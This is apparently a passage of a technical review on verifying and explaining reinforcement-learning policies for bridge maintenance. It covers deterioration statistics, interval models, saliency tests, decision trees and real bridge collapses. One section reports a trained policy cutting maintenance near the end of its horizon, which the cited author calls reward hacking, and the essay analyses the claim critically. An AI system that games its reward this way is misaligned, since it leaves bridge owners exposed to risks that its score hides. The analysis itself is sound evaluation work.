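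Yearly deterioration rates have to account for the time between inspections. If 8% of Fair bridges are Poor at the next visit two years later, the yearly rate is 1 − √0.92, or about 4.1%. Using 8% as the yearly rate would nearly double the estimated rate of deterioration.

Unrecorded repairs usually make deterioration look too slow. Suppose 60 of 1,000 Fair bridges would become Poor within a year, but crews repair 25 of them in time and nobody enters the work in the database. The records show only 35 bridges becoming Poor, a rate of 3.5% instead of 6%. Modellers often discard cases in which a rating improves, assuming someone repaired the bridge. This doesn't help here, because the 25 repaired bridges stayed Fair.

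Rating errors can have the opposite effect. With the 13% error rate from the FHWA counts, 13% of bridges that are Fair and stay Fair would appear to drop to Poor at the next inspection. If the modeller then discards every improvement, this removes the false recoveries but leaves the false drops in the data. Access to previous reports should reduce this effect in practice. The two biases will not necessarily cancel each other out.

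Owners also choose which bridges to treat. In the inventory data that Chen and his co-authors used, Good bridges marked for rehabilitation dropped to Fair five times as often as Good bridges left alone. Owners probably chose bridges with signs of trouble that the Good rating did not capture, and the work itself is unlikely to have damaged them. A policy trained on such figures would learn that rehabilitation harms Good bridges.

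Data are scarcest for bridges in the worst condition. Responsible owners repair or close a bridge long before it reaches rating 1, so there are few records of what happens to bridges at that rating, yet every failure in Gross's model passes through it. Suppose the records contain one failure in 20 bridge-years in Poor condition. The estimated annual failure rate is 5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion runs from 0.13% to 24.9%. With no failures, the estimate would be zero, but a true rate of up to 14% would still be compatible with the records at 95% confidence.

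### Calculating with ranges

Since the data support only a range for each transition probability, the tester can use that range in the model, making it an interval MDP. For a fixed policy, the model checker searches the ranges for the values that make failure most likely and those that make it least likely.

In the small example, suppose a repaired Poor bridge fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.10, and the chance of staying Poor falls correspondingly from 0.15 to 0.10. Failure is worse than staying Poor, so the worst case always uses 0.10. With one year left, the risk is zero for a Good bridge and 0.10 for a Poor one. With two years left, it is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 for Good and 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.11 for Poor. For a Good bridge with three years left, the result is

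0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.020, or 2.0%

The three-year failure probability therefore lies between 1.025% and 2.0%, and the 20-year probability between 9.6% and 17.5%. If an owner's 20-year limit is 15%, the single estimate falls within it, but the range extends above it, so it is unclear whether the policy meets the limit. Reporting the range is more honest because the single estimate omits this uncertainty.

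The width of the range depends on the records. In each row below, the estimated failure rate for Poor bridges is 5%. The calculation keeps the yearly chance of returning to Good at 0.8, except at the upper limit in the first row, where it has to be lower.

| Records of Poor bridges | 95% range for yearly failure | Three-year risk from Good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 20 bridge-years | 0.13% to 24.9% | 0.03% to 4.7% |
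| 10 failures in 200 bridge-years | 2.4% to 9.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 50 failures in 1,000 bridge-years | 3.7% to 6.5% | 0.8% to 1.3% |

In these examples only one rate is uncertain. If a model has many, the tester must widen each range so that all of them hold at once with the stated confidence. With four actions and nine ratings above failure, one bridge type has at least 36 uncertain rows. For 95% confidence overall, a simple and cautious rule divides the permitted 5% error among the rows, so each needs a range with about 99.9% confidence. Methods that learn an interval MDP from data also count the transitions, compute a range for each, and then solve the model for the worst case. The final statement gives a bound and its confidence level, for example that the failure probability is at most 4% and that the procedure behind this bound is right at least 95% of the time.

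This confidence accounts only for chance variation in the records, not for bias. If crews left a quarter of their repairs out of the database, more data would produce a narrower range around the wrong deterioration rate. The tester has to correct such biases first, or widen the ranges by judgement and say so.

Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic. The checker may use a different rate each year and combine the worst value for every condition, even if no real bridge could behave that way. If the worst-case result meets the limit, the owner can rely on it to the extent that the ranges are right. If it doesn't, the policy may still be safe, and it is worth finding out which range contributes most to the result and collecting data on it.

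Gross's result leaves little room for error in the deterioration rates. A bridge that starts at a rating of 7 has to drop seven times to fail. If each drop became 5% more likely and nothing else changed, the probability of that sequence would rise by a factor of 1.05⁷, or about 1.41. Applying this factor to the whole 3.55% failure probability gives 5.0%, the limit in his example. The estimate is crude, because faster deterioration also changes the timing of repairs and the time spent at each rating. A proper test would be quick, since each check takes less than a minute. Publishing the failure probability with all rates raised by 5%, 10% and 20% would be much more useful to an owner than reporting the original result to another decimal place.

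### Learning the rate during use

Morato and his colleagues include unknown deterioration parameters in the belief, so an owner doesn't have to settle on one rate for the life of a bridge. Each inspection updates the estimates of both the condition and the rate. Suppose a Fair bridge is equally likely to be a slow type, with a 5% yearly chance of becoming Poor, or a fast type, with a 20% chance. If accurate inspections show that it is still Fair after five years, the probability that it is the fast type falls from 50% to 30%. This method needs a larger model, because each condition state must be repeated for every possible rate.

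In tests on a component subject to fatigue, policies based on the full belief cost substantially less than conventional inspection rules, but the tests used a specified deterioration model. For a real structure, the modeller still has to decide which deterioration rates are possible, and any rate the modeller excludes will keep zero probability whatever inspections find.

### Railways and sewers

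Two studies that Gross cites address maintenance problems where such choices matter. One of them, *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning* (Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues, 2024), deals with railway maintenance. Inferring a POMDP means estimating the deterioration rates and the observation errors from the same records, which avoids a mistake that results from simple counting.

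If a bridge or a section of track is known to start in Fair condition and its next three reports are Fair, Poor and Fair, with no repair in between, counting the changes between reports would record one deterioration and one spontaneous recovery. With a true yearly deterioration rate of 2% and the error rates from the FHWA counts, there is a 92% chance that the condition was Fair at all three inspections and the middle report was wrong. In a joint estimate of deterioration and error rates, this history would therefore add very little to the deterioration rate. A robust solution has to perform acceptably across the models that fit the records, not only in the most likely one. This robustness is a training goal, so the owner would still need to check the failure probability separately.

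Jimenez-Roa, Simão and colleagues (2024) apply reinforcement learning to sewer pipes that deteriorate through several states in *Maintenance strategies for sewer pipes with multi-state degradation and deep reinforcement learning*. For long-lived assets like these, the shape of the deterioration curve can matter as much as its average speed. In an example with invented numbers, one model gives a sound pipe a 2% chance of becoming Poor every year. In another, the yearly rate rises steadily from zero for a new pipe to 4% at age 20 and 8% at age 40.

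| | Poor by age 20 | Poor by age 40 | Sound at 20 but Poor by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 33% | 55% | 33% |
| Rate rising with age | 33% | 80% | 70% |

(The last column is a share of the pipes still sound at age 20.)

An owner who knows only how many pipes are Poor at age 20 can't tell these models apart. Knowing when the pipes became Poor would help, because 18% are Poor by age 10 under the constant rate and only about 10% under the rising rate. Nothing in the constant-rate model would lead a policy trained on it to treat a sound 35-year-old pipe differently from a sound 5-year-old one. The policy could pass an exact check against that model and still schedule far too few inspections for old pipes if the true rate rises with age.

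Widening the range to cover every rate from 0% to 8% at every age would include both models, but in the worst case new pipes would then deteriorate as fast as 40-year-old ones. Adding age to the state gives a more useful answer but makes the model larger. The tester can then run the unchanged policy on each deterioration curve that fits the records and report the highest failure probability.

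## Explaining the policy and testing the explanation

A failure probability doesn't explain any single decision. The engineer responsible for bridge 2 wants to know why the policy repairs it this year and what would have changed that choice. An auditor looks for patterns over many years, such as a bridge that the policy keeps passing over in favor of others, and a developer looks for faults to fix before the next training run. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) divide the audience similarly and argue that each group has its own criteria for a good explanation.

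Explanations of maintenance policies are still rare. *AI-Driven Decision-Making for Urban Infrastructure Life-Cycle Extension*, a doctoral proposal at Delft (Sterrenberg, 2025), describes the problem as largely unaddressed in reinforcement learning for infrastructure. Gross applied four explanation methods to his three-bridge policy and published numbers detailed enough to test some of his conclusions.

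### Which inputs change the output

The first method is saliency, which measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in one input:

$$\text{saliency of input } i=\left|\frac{\partial \pi(o)}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

Here *o* is the list of seven inputs, *fᵢ* is one of them, and π(*o*) is the network's output. Gross averaged the saliency over 22,394 states that the policy can reach, which is more thorough than usual. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically compute saliency for one trained policy in a few situations and judge the result by eye.

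| Input | Range | Average saliency | Standard deviation | Average × range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0–20 | 2.53 | 7.91 | 51 |
| Year within the budget cycle | 0–3 | 2.41 | 5.01 | 7 |
| Rating of bridge 1 | 0–9 | 2.09 | 2.27 | 19 |
| Remaining budget | 0–10 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 15 |
| Rating of bridge 2 | 0–9 | 1.28 | 2.10 | 12 |
| Rating of bridge 3 | 0–9 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 8 |
| Opening-step flag | 0–1 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

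Gross concludes that the two time inputs matter most and that bridge 1 matters most among the bridges. But saliency is a slope per unit of input, and the inputs have different units. One step in the budget cycle is a third of that input's range, while one calendar year is a twentieth. The last column, which is not in the study, gives each slope multiplied by the input's range. On this measure, the year within the cycle drops from second place to sixth. The correction is crude because slopes vary, and it applies only if the network receives the raw numbers. If the software rescales all inputs to the same range, the original order holds. The three bridge ratings share a scale, so their order is the same either way.

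Saliency also varies widely around these averages. The standard deviation for the year is three times the average, as it would be if the saliency were 27 in one state out of eleven and zero in the others. The year may therefore matter a lot in a few states and hardly at all in the rest.

The flag in the last row changes once, after the model has drawn the starting ratings, and then stays the same for the rest of the run, so it can't explain why the policy repairs a bridge in one year and not in another. Yet its score is almost three-quarters of bridge 3's. A score of this size therefore doesn't prove that an input influences any decision.

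A tester can also check saliency by replacing the trained weights with random ones and recomputing the ranking. If the order hardly changes, it doesn't reflect anything the network has learned. The tester can also plant a known fault, for example by training a policy that never receives bridge 3's rating, and see whether the ranking reveals it. Rachum and colleagues cite 2020 work by Adebayo and others that tested explanations of other kinds of model against known bugs.

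### Blurring the rating of bridge 1

For the second method, Gross gave the network less precise ratings for bridge 1. The network received a 2 for any rating from 0 to 3, a 5 for ratings from 4 to 6, and a 7 for ratings from 7 to 9. In the model, the bridge still deteriorated through all ten ratings. COOL-MC then rebuilt the chain and recomputed the failure probability, which fell from 3.547% to 3.542%.

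Bridge 1's rating has the highest saliency of the three, but blurring it makes almost no difference to safety. This can happen because saliency measures how much the network's output changes, while the policy depends only on which action scores highest. Suppose a network scores repair at 12 − 2*c* and doing nothing at 5 − 2*c*, where *c* is the rating. Both slopes have size 2, but repair wins by 7 points at every rating, so the rating never changes the action. Now suppose repair scores 3.1 − 0.1*c* and doing nothing scores 2.65. The slope for repair has size only 0.1, but the rating determines the action, because the network repairs at 4 or lower and waits at 5 or higher.

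Another possible reason is that three bands still separate a good bridge from a bad one, and treating a 9 like a 7 may do little harm. The 3.55% also counts failures on any bridge, so if most of them happen on bridges 2 and 3, the total would barely change however little information the network had about bridge 1.

Gross concludes that coarse ratings of bridge 1 are enough for this policy, and his test supports that. He also suggests reducing the whole scale to three or five levels to speed up training and checking. The test doesn't support this, because he kept exact ratings for the other two bridges and all ten levels in the deterioration model. The result also gives only limited reassurance about inspection errors, because a 9 reported as an 8 stays in the same band but a 6 reported as a 7 does not.

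Removing an input completely is a harsher test. Gross calls this feature pruning in a study of platelet ordering, and uses a model checker to measure how the policy's behaviour changes without the input. For the bridges, a tester could feed the network a constant 7 for each bridge in turn and compare the three failure probabilities.

Such tests can reveal a weakness in a policy that passes its safety check. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, the trained policy achieves the best survival probability possible in its model, but feature pruning and a related ranking show that it relies mainly on earlier doses rather than the patient's changing condition. A policy like this may work in the model but fail on patients whose earlier treatment followed a different pattern.

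Recomputing a failure probability gives stronger evidence than a saliency ranking. The recomputed probability is in the same units as the safety requirement, and it weights each state by how often it occurs, whereas the saliency average gives a state reached once in a million runs the same weight as a common one. But the result applies only to the change the tester made, the property they checked, and the model they used.

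### Whether the policy neglects bridge 3

Gross also computed saliency for states where one bridge is rated 3 or lower and the others 5 or higher. He expected the worst bridge's rating to rank first.

| Worst bridge | Saliency of its own rating | Rank of its own rating | Highest-ranked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 1st | Its own rating |
| 2 | 1.11 | 3rd | Rating of bridge 1 (1.43) |
| 3 | 1.23 | 6th | Year within the budget cycle (4.03) |

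He calls this a structural bias towards bridge 1 and a possible gap in the policy's coverage of bridge 3. By one measure, bridge 2 looks worse, because the saliency of its rating falls from 1.28 on average to 1.11 when it is the worst bridge, while the saliency of bridge 3's rating rises from 0.88 to 1.23 when bridge 3 is the worst.

However, a low saliency doesn't necessarily mean that the policy neglects the bridge. If a policy repaired bridge 3 every year whatever its condition, the saliency of bridge 3's rating would be zero, yet bridge 3 would be the best-maintained of the three. In a third of all states, the network chooses major maintenance for bridge 3 and only minor maintenance for the other two, so the bridge with the lowest saliency gets the most expensive treatment. But the network's third most common choice, in 4.1% of states, is major maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and none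 for bridge 3.

The three bridges also differ from one another in the model. If bridge 1 deteriorates faster, a good policy should react more strongly to its rating. Gross suggests retraining with a network that treats the bridges interchangeably, so that swapping two bridges' ratings swaps their repairs. That would suit identical bridges, but for different ones the network would also need inputs that describe each bridge, such as its deterioration rate.

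Saliency can't settle whether the unequal treatment is a fault, but two further checks probably could. The first is to compute the failure probability of each bridge separately. If bridge 3 accounts for most of the 3.55%, the policy is failing it. The second uses action labels, which record the network's choice in every state of the chain so that a formula can refer to it:

P=?(◇ (bridge 3 at 3 or lower ∧ "nothing on bridge 3"))

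This gives the probability that the policy ever leaves bridge 3 alone when it is in serious condition.

### Giving the network the wrong year

Gross changed the year that the network receives and found evidence that the policy reduces maintenance near the end of the 20 years. He replaced years 0, 4, 8 and 12 with 16, years 1, 5, 9 and 13 with 17, and so on, which made the network always act as it would in the last four years. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. He calls the reduction in maintenance reward hacking, meaning that the policy earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

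The test shows that the policy behaves differently in the last four years, and that behaving this way throughout would double the risk. The reward is a plausible cause, because a late failure loses few points, but the test can't prove it. In training, the bridges in years 16 to 19 had been in use for at least 16 years. The altered inputs combine those years with nearly new bridges, and some of the network's choices may be poor because it had little training on that combination.

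Gross adds that "other budget cycles are the same as baseline", which probably means that he also fixed the year within each earlier cycle and got about 3.55% each time. If so, the neglect at the end adds almost nothing to the published failure probability, because a policy that never reduces its maintenance fails about as often within the 20 years. A bridge neglected from year 16 would mostly fail after year 20, when the model ends. An owner who keeps bridges open beyond that point would face this risk. The owner might reduce it by continuing to give the network an earlier year as input, but would first have to test this on a model that covers a longer period.

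In a similar test, Gross fixed the year within the budget cycle. He rechecked only the probability that the budget reaches exactly zero, not the failure probability.

| Cycle year given to the network | Probability of an empty budget |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.17×10⁻⁶ |
| Always 0 | 1.43×10⁻⁷ |
| Always 1 | 1.49×10⁻⁶ |
| Always 2 | 4.89×10⁻⁶ |
| Always 3 | 4.16×10⁻⁷ |

He concludes that the policy takes the cycle into account but hasn't learned to use up the budget just before it reloads, since the probability is low for cycle year 3. But by his own description, the budget returns to 10 units in cycle year 3 before the simulator deducts that year's costs, so any money left from the old budget is already gone. The last chance to spend it is cycle year 2, when the probability peaks. The figures would therefore also fit a policy that has learned to use up the budget before it reloads.

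Neither reading has strong support, because all these probabilities are tiny and an exactly empty budget is a poor measure of running out of money. The test also creates impossible inputs, because the calendar year already determines the position in the cycle. Year 4 is always the start of a cycle, but in three of the four tests the network receives year 4 with a different cycle year. The end-of-run test avoided this by replacing each year with one at the same point in the cycle. Overlapping inputs also make tests of this kind hard to interpret. If removing the cycle year changed nothing, the network might be deriving it from the calendar year.

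### Replacing one action with another

The fourth method changes the policy's actions. Gross replaced every minor repair with a major one, which altered 37 of the joint actions, and the probability of an empty budget rose about 19-fold, to 2.2×10⁻⁵. He takes this as a measure of how much the policy's low spending depends on cheap repairs. An owner would also want to know the failure probability, which could rise or fall. Each repair would be stronger, but the most common combination would cost 6 units instead of 4, so each budget would cover it only once.

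In the platelet study, Gross replaced medium-large orders with smaller ones and rechecked the risks of running out of platelets and of overstocking. Neither risk changed much, which suggests that the policy places those orders when enough platelets are already in stock.

For the bridges, Gross also reports that changing every replacement to major maintenance leaves the failure probability at 3.55%, and concludes that replacement is "entirely dispensable at no safety cost". This holds for the trained policy, perhaps because that policy hardly ever replaces a bridge, but a safer policy might depend on replacement.

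### Policies that people can read

All these methods describe a neural network after training. Sterrenberg warns that such descriptions can be incomplete or misleading. She prefers policies that are readable from the start, but notes that these policies can be hard to scale to complex systems.

A decision tree is a readable policy made of a series of questions, such as whether bridge 2 is below 5. A tree can be made by copying a trained network, as in VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common procedure for this. A program records what the network does in many states and fits a tree to those decisions. It then collects the states that the tree's decisions lead to, looks up what the network would do there, and fits the tree again. The second round is necessary because a single wrong decision by the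 tree can lead to states that the network would have avoided.

A tree that usually agrees with the network isn't necessarily as safe. In the Good–Poor–Failed example, a tree that never chooses repair would match 93% of the policy's decisions over three years, starting from Good, because the bridge is usually Good and needs no repair. Its failure probability would be 5.4%, compared with 1.025% for the policy. An owner who wants to use the tree has to run the safety check on the tree itself.

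Copied trees can also be too large to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026) report in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted rules often remain too complex for people to understand. Their method simplifies the tree step by step and reruns the policy to measure how each candidate edit affects its score. They tested it on standard control problems. For a bridge network, the reruns would also need to measure how each edit affects the failure probability.

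Moayyedi and Yang train the tree directly. At first, each question has a soft answer, a probability of taking one branch or the other, which allows the usual training methods to work. During training these probabilities move towards 0 and 1, and a penalty on complexity removes most of the questions. They applied the method to steel bridge girders, describing condition by the shares *s₁* to *s₄* in four states from best to worst. After pruning, one question remained:

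repair if 5.72*s₁* − 0.663*s₂* ≤ 3.88, and otherwise carry out minor maintenance

The two halves of the table come from separate sets of 1,000 simulated histories.

| Policy | Average life-cycle cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,541 | |
| Full soft tree | 1,577 | +2.4% from network |
| One-question rule | 1,594 | +3.5% from network |
| One-question rule, second set | 1,591 | |
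| The same rule with an added agency trigger | 1,561 | −1.9% from rule |
| Optimised reliability thresholds | 1,759 | +11% from rule |
| Rule based on the most common condition state | 2,133 | +34% from rule |

The simpler rule's average cost is 3.5% higher, though part of that difference may be chance, because costs vary so much between histories that each average has a standard error of about 20. The rule is easy to examine. Whatever the value of *s₂*, it switches to repair when *s₁* is between 68% and 71%, so in effect it repairs a bridge once less than about 70% of its girders are in the best state. A reader can also see that it never rehabilitates or replaces anything, even if half the girders are in the worst state. As an example of a trigger an agency might require, Moayyedi and Yang added rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girders are in the worst state, and the average cost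 fell slightly. Finding and fixing the same gap in a neural network would be much harder.

This example has one type of element and no shared budget. Simple rules can perform much worse when good decisions are complicated. In Moayyedi and Yang's test on artificial data, an ordinary tree with at most 15 questions classified 57% of cases correctly, compared with 98% for a neural network. Their own kind of tree reached 92%, but it started with 63 questions. They caution that the girder rule depends on their assumed costs and deterioration rates, which bridge owners would have to review before using the rule.

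Threshold rules are simpler still. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) describes a standard rule that replaces a component when its predicted probability of failure in the next period exceeds a limit. A common default limit is the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a replacement after failure. If these costs are 1 and 20, the limit is 5%. This default can perform poorly, so it is better to fit the limit to data when they are available. In *Risk or Replace* (2026), a threshold that adapts to incoming data had a 0.63% lower average cost rate on real data than a more elaborate statistical policy, though it did slightly worse with only five training examples. Neither policy was a neural network. *Planning or Learning* (2026) compares learned policies with a rule that maintains bearings once they reach a critical state, starting with the one closest to failure. This ordering also determines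 which assets to treat first when the budget can't cover all of them.

In the three-bridge model, a rule short enough to memorise appears to keep every bridge from failing. The rule is to replace one bridge in each of the first two years of every budget cycle, taking the three in turn. This costs 8 of the 10 units. No bridge waits more than seven years between replacements. If a replacement always restores a bridge to 9, the bridge can lose at most six points before its next turn. The third bridge waits four years for its first replacement but starts at 7 or better, so no bridge falls below 3. Even if replacement restored a bridge only to 7, none would fail.

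No owner would adopt this rule, because it replaces a recently opened bridge in the first year. But it uses the same budget as the trained policy and avoids the 3.55% failure probability by using the action that Gross calls dispensable. Before trying to explain a neural network, it would be sensible to compare it with a few readable rules like this one.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

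An explanation is useful to a reviewing engineer if it helps them reject bad recommendations. The available evidence comes from other tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received written explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
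|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

With these rates, the share of correct decisions rises from about 62% to 65%. The improvement comes entirely from people following correct advice more often. They were no better at catching wrong advice, and the small drop in that row could be due to chance. A bridge owner reviews recommendations mainly to catch the wrong ones.

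The experiment also varied whether people could see the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. When the two assessments agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the advice was no more accurate in those cases. An engineer could similarly trust a wrong repair because a saliency ranking and a copied decision tree both support it. Both come from the same network, so their agreement is weak evidence that the repair is right.

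The participants were not professional car buyers, and they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Those who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often, so experienced bridge engineers might do better. Still, the result fits earlier work. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes mixed results, including an income-prediction experiment in which explanations based on input features, the type that includes saliency, tended to make people rely more on wrong advice.

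The results are better when people look for a fault in the policy as a whole, which is closer to an auditor's work than to approving one year's repairs. Rachum and colleagues describe an experiment by Olson and others with a program that played the video game Space Invaders with its own ship hidden from it. Non-experts identified the flaw 57% of the time at first and 90% after seeing altered game scenes that would have changed the program's action. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared fixed video summaries of a driving program with a tool for searching its behaviour. According to Rachum and colleagues, searching helped people identify faults.

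Rachum and colleagues propose judging explanation methods by whether they help repair a broken policy. In one of their planned tests, a data centre's cooling system has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. An AI coding program tries to fix the policy, with or without an explanation method, and the score is how well the repaired policy performs. They have published the design but no results.

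A bridge owner could run a small test of the explanations with engineers. A developer swaps the ratings of bridges 2 and 3 before they reach the policy network, and a model checker computes how much this raises the failure probability. Half the engineers receive the ratings and recommended repairs for several years, and the other half also receive the explanations. If both groups find the swap equally often, the explanations aren't helping engineers find that kind of fault.

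## Failures that the model leaves out

Verifying a policy and explaining it both depend on which events the modeller included. In Gross's model, a bridge starts with a rating of 7 or better and can fail only by wearing out, dropping at most one rating a year. The policy therefore has at least seven yearly chances to act before any failure.

This is why the lowest possible failure probability in the model is exactly 0%. The figure also depends on repairs that work, because if every action left some chance of a drop in rating, a long enough run of bad luck would bring a bridge to 0 under any policy. The lowest possible probability of reaching poor condition is also 0%, so some policy is certain to keep all three bridges at 5 or better for 20 years, which few owners would believe of real bridges on a tight budget.

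Gross's model does not allow for failure without warning, although he begins his study with three collapses, in Minneapolis, Genoa and Dresden, and writes that failure "can strike without warning". The investigations of these collapses, and of a fourth in Pittsburgh, show what a model would need to include.

### A design error in Minneapolis

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008). The collapse began at gusset plates, the steel plates that join the beams of a truss. American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse* reports that the plates at eight of the 112 joints were half as thick as they should have been.

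The bridge stood for about 40 years despite this error. Renovations in 1977 and 1998 made it heavier, and on the day of the collapse a crew had placed sand, gravel and equipment on two closed lanes for repaving. Roads & Bridges' *NTSB releases report on I-35W bridge collapse* gives the probable cause as the design error combined with the added weight and that day's traffic and construction loads, without citing any neglected repair.

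Inspectors had rated the superstructure 4 for more than a decade, so a policy acting on ratings would have ordered work on the bridge. But that work would probably have dealt with rust and cracks, and NTSB (2008) ruled out corrosion and existing cracks as causes of the collapse. The usual calculation of how much weight a bridge can carry would not have revealed the thin gusset plates either, because the guidance for it left them out.

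To represent this collapse, a model would need to track the load on the joints and their strength, with strength kept separate from the condition rating. It would also have to allow for maintenance that does harm, such as repaving that adds weight. Gross's model includes the cost of repaving but not the added weight.

### Steel hidden in concrete

Part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe at 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024 (Marx, 2025, *Carolabrücke in Dresden*). Marx led the investigation, and its summary, *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), states that there were no warning signs. The bridge was made of prestressed concrete, in which tightly stretched steel tendons hold the concrete together.

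The main cause of the Carola Bridge collapse was a form of corrosion in which hydrogen makes highly stressed steel crack. MarxKrontal's *Vorläufige Erkenntnisse zur Ursache und Hergang des Teileinsturzes der Carolabrücke* (2024) explains that some steels, including the Hennigsdorf steel used in Dresden, are so sensitive that brief contact with rain or condensation during construction can start the corrosion. TU Dresden's *Expert report on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024) adds that decades of traffic then fatigued the damaged steel. Bridgeweb reports that more than 68% of the tendons in the collapsed section were severely damaged. The investigation concluded that the usual inspections could not have predicted the collapse.

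A model would have to allow a bridge like this to drop straight from an acceptable rating to 0. The probability of that drop would depend on the type of steel and the years of traffic, and hardly at all on the current rating.

Engineers already knew about the hazard. *Anlage zum Gutachten* (2025), an annex to the Dresden report, lists a 2011 instruction from the federal transport ministry on this kind of cracking. Wilhelm, Scheerer and colleagues (2015), in *Materialuntersuchungen an Hennigsdorfer Spannstahl aus Brückenbauwerken*, tested the same type of steel from other bridges and noted that systematic data on the causes were still missing. Even so, Scheerer, Schacht and colleagues, in *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, write that nobody in Germany had expected a bridge in use to collapse without warning. Someone who knew which steel was in the tendons could have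 listed this hazard but would have found it hard to give it a probability.

The stays that held up the deck of the Morandi bridge in Genoa were also steel cables encased in concrete. The bridge collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people, and court-appointed experts traced the collapse to corrosion in one of the stays. The operator had planned to strengthen them but had not started the work. A model of this bridge would need to allow the true condition to be worse than the rating and include a delay between deciding on a repair and finishing it.

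### Fourteen years of the same recommendation

The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park on 28 January 2022, with a bus and several cars on it. Nobody is known to have died. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) documents that inspectors had been describing the problem for years.

| Date | What inspectors reported about the steel legs | Superstructure rating |
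|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Holes of up to 2 by 4 inches in the southwest leg | 5 |
| 2007 | Stiffening plates rusted through, first recommendation to reinforce them | 5 |
| 2013 | Holes of up to 11 by 11 inches | 4 |
| September 2021 | Holes of up to 12 by 12 inches, repairs recommended again | 4 |
| January 2022 | Collapse | |

Clogged drains had let water run down the legs, where wet debris collected and the steel rusted. The collapse started when a plate near the foot of the southwest leg broke. Most of this plate had lost about 87.5% of its original thickness.

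The city dealt with the most urgent items in the inspection reports, such as missing weight-limit signs and a brace that was about to fall off. It never repaired the legs. Inspectors had given that work the state's priority code 2, meaning it was due within 24 months, but the state's tracking system produced reports only on codes 0 and 1. A state engineer told the investigators that lower priorities "fall off of any type of report".

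The bridge collapsed four months after inspectors had rated it 4. In Gross's model, a bridge rated 4 needs at least four years to fail. FHWA concluded that a rating of 3 or 2 would have been more appropriate, but even a bridge rated 2 would need at least two years to fail in the model. A single rating for the whole superstructure can't show that one plate is about to break. The inspection plans also left the legs off the list of parts whose failure could bring the bridge down, because the engineer who signed the later plan thought they carried only compression.

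Accurate measurements of the remaining steel would probably not have saved the bridge. The NTSB thinks they were unlikely to change the city's response, because the city had already ignored the recommendation to repair the legs. A learned policy might only have repeated this recommendation, but in Gross's model an affordable repair always happens in the year the policy selects it.

The investigators also found that a correct load calculation would have led the city to close the bridge. The calculation in use had understated the asphalt on the deck by nearly half and left out some of the effects of corrosion. Closure is not among the four actions in Gross's model, although it is the quickest way to protect people from a bridge that might fail suddenly.

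### Listing the hazards first

Gross recommends designing the model together with bridge engineers. The modelers and engineers should meet before anyone chooses the states and actions, because that choice determines which failures the model can represent.

For each bridge, structural engineers can identify the parts that would bring it down if they broke, and check whether anyone has recalculated the strength of those parts for the deck's present weight. They can also identify the steel that inspectors can't see, the events that would damage several bridges at once, and the people who would have to carry out each repair. They then decide whether to include each hazard in the model or control it in some other way.

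| Hazard | Change to the model | Possible source for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden fracture | A direct transition from every rating to 0 | Collapse records for similar bridges, engineers' estimates |
| Hidden flaw, such as sensitive steel | A yes/no variable for each bridge that the policy cannot see | Construction records, tests on samples |
| Flood | One random event each year that affects all the bridges | River records, surveys of the foundations |
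| Repairs that come late or never | A chance that ordered work does not happen | The owner's completion records |

Records of which repairs were completed may become easier to get in Pennsylvania. After the Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed, NTSB (2024) asked the state's transport department to publish yearly figures on which recommended repairs bridge owners have completed.

### A risk that no policy can remove

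Suppose each bridge has a probability of 10⁻⁴ per year of failing suddenly, whatever its rating. Three bridges over 20 years make 60 bridge-years, so the probability of at least one sudden failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{60}\approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. Since no maintenance action affects this probability, the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve rises from 0% to at least 0.6%. If sudden failures occur independently of the trained policy's 3.55% risk from slow deterioration, the total is 1 − 0.9645 × 0.994, or 4.1%.

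| Sudden failures per bridge and year | Three bridges, 20 years, sudden failures only | Total for Gross's policy | 100 bridges, 20 years, sudden failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.06% | 3.6% | 2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 4.1% | 18% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5% | 5.0% | 39% |
| 10⁻³ | 5.8% | 9.2% | 86% |

A sudden-failure rate just above 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ would push the policy over the 5% limit in Gross's example. A stricter limit could be impossible for any policy to meet. The most lenient JCSS target for a main bridge allows a 0.65% chance of failure for three bridges over 20 years, and a sudden-failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would account for nearly all of that.

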